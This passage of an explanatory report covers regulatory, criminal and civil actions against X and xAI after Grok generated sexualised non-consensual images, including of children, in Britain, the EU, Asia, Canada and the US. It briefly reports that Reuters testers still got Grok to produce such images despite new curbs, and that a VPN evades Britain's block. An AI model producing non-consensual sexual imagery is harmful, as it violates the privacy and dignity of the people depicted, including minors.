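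On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on handling reports and complaints about it. It dropped the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had met those duties. Ofcom had found that accounts with no proof of age could, under specific conditions, still open pornographic posts on X. It wrote that this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it after Ofcom raised it.

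The narrowed case still covers pictures of children, because CSAM is illegal content whoever sees it. Ofcom set aside the part about what children can see on X.

Some coverage of the October update made it look as though Ofcom had also tested Grok's latest safeguards. In the middle of its account of the update, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) included a finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subject had not consented. The article credited Reuters, and the finding matches a test Reuters had run itself. In *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, nine Reuters reporters described giving Grok a series of prompts after X announced its restrictions. The result is good evidence that Grok's safeguards were failing around the beginning of February, but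 it does not show how Grok behaved in October. Ofcom does not report such a finding on its case page.

xAI had by then made one more change in Britain. It blocked people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content in the Grok app, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*. The Italian news site pointed out that a VPN, which hides a user's location, gets around the block.

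In October, nine months into its investigation, Ofcom was still gathering evidence. Before it can fine X, it must issue a provisional notice setting out its case and give X a chance to respond. It had not yet issued that notice, and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

In May X promised to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster, and by October it was meeting the agreed times. Ofcom told MLex that those commitments were separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). The faster reviews therefore don't show how quickly X removes intimate images.

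X has also gone to court, with Meta and TikTok, over Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation. Ofcom wants to know how many posts the companies removed and how many users saw harmful content. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called the demand the "most burdensome" it had received from any regulator. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had already narrowed its request. The companies are not challenging the Grok investigation, but if they win, Ofcom may find it harder to get the kind of figures that outsiders had to estimate in January.

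### Other British measures

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has opened investigations into X and xAI that cover how xAI developed Grok and how the companies deployed it. The ICO is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful altered images. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether Grok alters it in a public thread or in a private app, so the ICO can also examine private use, which Ofcom mostly cannot do under the Online Safety Act.

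In Britain, it was already an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. On 6 February 2026 it also became an offence to create such an image or ask for one. The change matters for Grok because its account, rather than the person who requested the image, often posted it. But prosecutors cannot use the new offence against people who requested the images in the CCDH's count, which ended on 8 January, four weeks before the offence took effect.

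On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its case, the government announced plans to ban nudification tools. In September Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only a few weeks to introduce safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

In June, Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, sued SpaceXAI for misuse of private information over fake sexualised images of her that she says users made with Grok. Her claim concerns only images of her, so she does not need to show how many others Grok made.

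### The European Commission's investigation and the ban on nudification tools

The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and analyse the risks their services create and take measures to reduce them. They report on this every year. The Commission's formal proceedings, opened on 26 January, prevent the EU's national regulators from enforcing the DSA against X for the same suspected breaches, as the law firm RPC explained in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The Commission had still not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote about the case on 3 December.

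Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She also studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, because X might argue that Grok is a separate product made by another company. She found that xAI offers Grok in three variants, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system", which X would also have to assess.

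Vergnolle's argument is strongest for the Grok account on X, which replies and posts pictures in X's threads. It is harder to apply to the separate Grok website, whose users may never open X. The omission is probably a more serious fault in the later reports than in the first, because Grok could not generate images until August 2024. Vergnolle's full study has not yet been published, and the Commission may interpret the law differently.

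She found a second weakness in how X dealt with children. The reports treat protecting minors mostly as checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. In one of them, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Age checks can keep a child from opening an adult post, but they don't protect a girl whose photograph a stranger asks Grok to alter, and who may not have an account.

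In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching the DSA's transparency rules, before the surge in Grok's images began. On 15 July 2026 the Commission approved an action plan from X, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. The plan almost certainly responds to the December decision, since the Commission had made no finding about Grok that X could put right. The approval does not settle the Grok investigation.

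A ban on AI nudification tools took effect under the EU's AI Act at the beginning of December. Vergnolle questioned whether new legal provisions were better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. She argued that X already had to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and that Grok lacked safeguards because the company had removed them or never built them.

Her objection is convincing for Grok on X. The DSA already applied, and a further prohibition will achieve little if the Commission takes years to enforce the existing duties. The case for a new rule is stronger for the many nudification tools that run on small websites and messaging channels, because the DSA's risk-assessment duty falls on very large platforms. A ban on the tools can reach their makers without anyone first having to show that a platform managed its risks badly. It also gives regulators a simpler question to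 answer than whether a company's risk assessment was good enough.

### Ireland and France

The Commission's proceedings limit what national regulators can do under the DSA, but not under other laws. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Irish regulator is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data, built data protection into the design of its service and assessed the impact of risky processing in advance. The DSA imposes a duty similar to the last of these, but the GDPR's concerns the people whose data a company uses, not only the users of a platform.

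Irish police were investigating about 200 individual complaints in mid-January and 244 by 3 March, roughly half of them involving suspected CSAM. These complaints came from one small country, and people could report a picture only if they knew about it, so the number can't be used to check the CCDH's estimate. The complaints do show that the harm reached ordinary people as well as celebrities.

Prosecutors in Paris had opened a criminal investigation into X before the Grok affair, over suspected abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. They later extended it to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. On 3 February investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutors said absences would not stop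 the investigation.

In March, the prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy over deepfakes to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they could prove it, the case would be about a surge that Musk wanted, rather than careless safeguards. There is little public evidence that he wanted it, because the surge followed his own bikini posts but the timing does not establish his intent.

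### The blocks in Asia and the finding in Canada

The three countries that blocked Grok soon restored access. The Philippines did so after five days, once xAI had promised to remove specific tools. Malaysia waited twelve days, until X said it had added safety measures. Indonesia, which had called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, ended its block on 1 February, after about three weeks.

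The blocks may have put pressure on X, which announced its broadest restrictions on 14 January, after the first two blocks had begun. Other governments were pressing X at the same time, so the effect of the blocks is hard to isolate. Malaysia and the Philippines let Grok return based on the companies' assurances. Less than two weeks later, Reuters published its test showing gaps in the safeguards.

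Canada's government ruled out a ban on X early on. The country's Privacy Commissioner took longer to act than the Asian governments, but formally found on 11 June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Ofcom and the European Commission had made no comparable finding by then.

### The American lawsuits

The US cases rest on several legal theories. Ashley St. Clair filed her case in a New York state court. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued after a Grok user altered pictures of them into sexual abuse images without their knowledge. They want damages and an order stopping Grok from producing such pictures. The city of Baltimore sued nine days later under consumer protection law. Other plaintiffs have since alleged that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material and left out standard industry safeguards. Both claims were still only allegations when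 Vergnolle described them in December.

The outcome of these cases depends largely on whether the courts treat xAI as the maker of the images. US law gives online services broad protection from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs have good reason to focus on xAI's own choices about Grok's design and output. Musk's position is that a request to Grok is like an upload, which suggests that the user is responsible. Commentators in Britain also raised the question of who made the images. Charlotte Wilson told Euronews (2026) that the issue was "not about hosting harmful content" but about a tool, linked to the platform, that generated it.

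### The free-speech objections

Musk's main public response to the British government was to accuse it of wanting to suppress free speech. On 9 January the prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the images unlawful and said all options were on the table, which raised the possibility of a ban on X. Musk replied the next day that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it fascist. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X.

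Ofcom said the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see", The Record reported. That answers the complaint that Britain is censoring Americans, but not that it is censoring its own citizens. A better answer to that complaint is that the law at issue concerns intimate pictures of people who have not agreed to them, and sexual pictures of children. The US has similar prohibitions, including the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, whether or not they are AI-generated. American state officials were also among those demanding that xAI stop.

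The objection is stronger against a block on the whole of X, which would also cut millions of people off from lawful speech. Ofcom wrote in February that the law sets a high bar for blocking a site, and that it was unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

Legislators also have to decide how far a criminal law should reach beyond nudity. In the spring, Canadian members of Parliament extended a bill on intimate images to AI-generated and "nearly nude" pictures. They rejected a wider proposal that would have covered sexualised or humiliating scenes, such as a person in a transparent bathing suit or covered in bruises. The wider wording would have applied to more of the images users asked Grok for, but courts would have had to judge when a picture of a clothed person is humiliating enough to be a crime.

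The European Commission faces pressure from the US administration to scale back its enforcement of the DSA. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should find this pressure easiest to resist in the Grok case, because hardly anyone doubts that CSAM is illegal. If it cannot act here, she expects it to struggle with disinformation and addictive design, where people disagree about what the law should forbid. Her argument is sound for the images of children, but fewer than 1% of the sexualised images in the CCDH's sample appeared to show a child. Whether the images of adults are illegal depends on the country, what the image shows and often whether the person consented.
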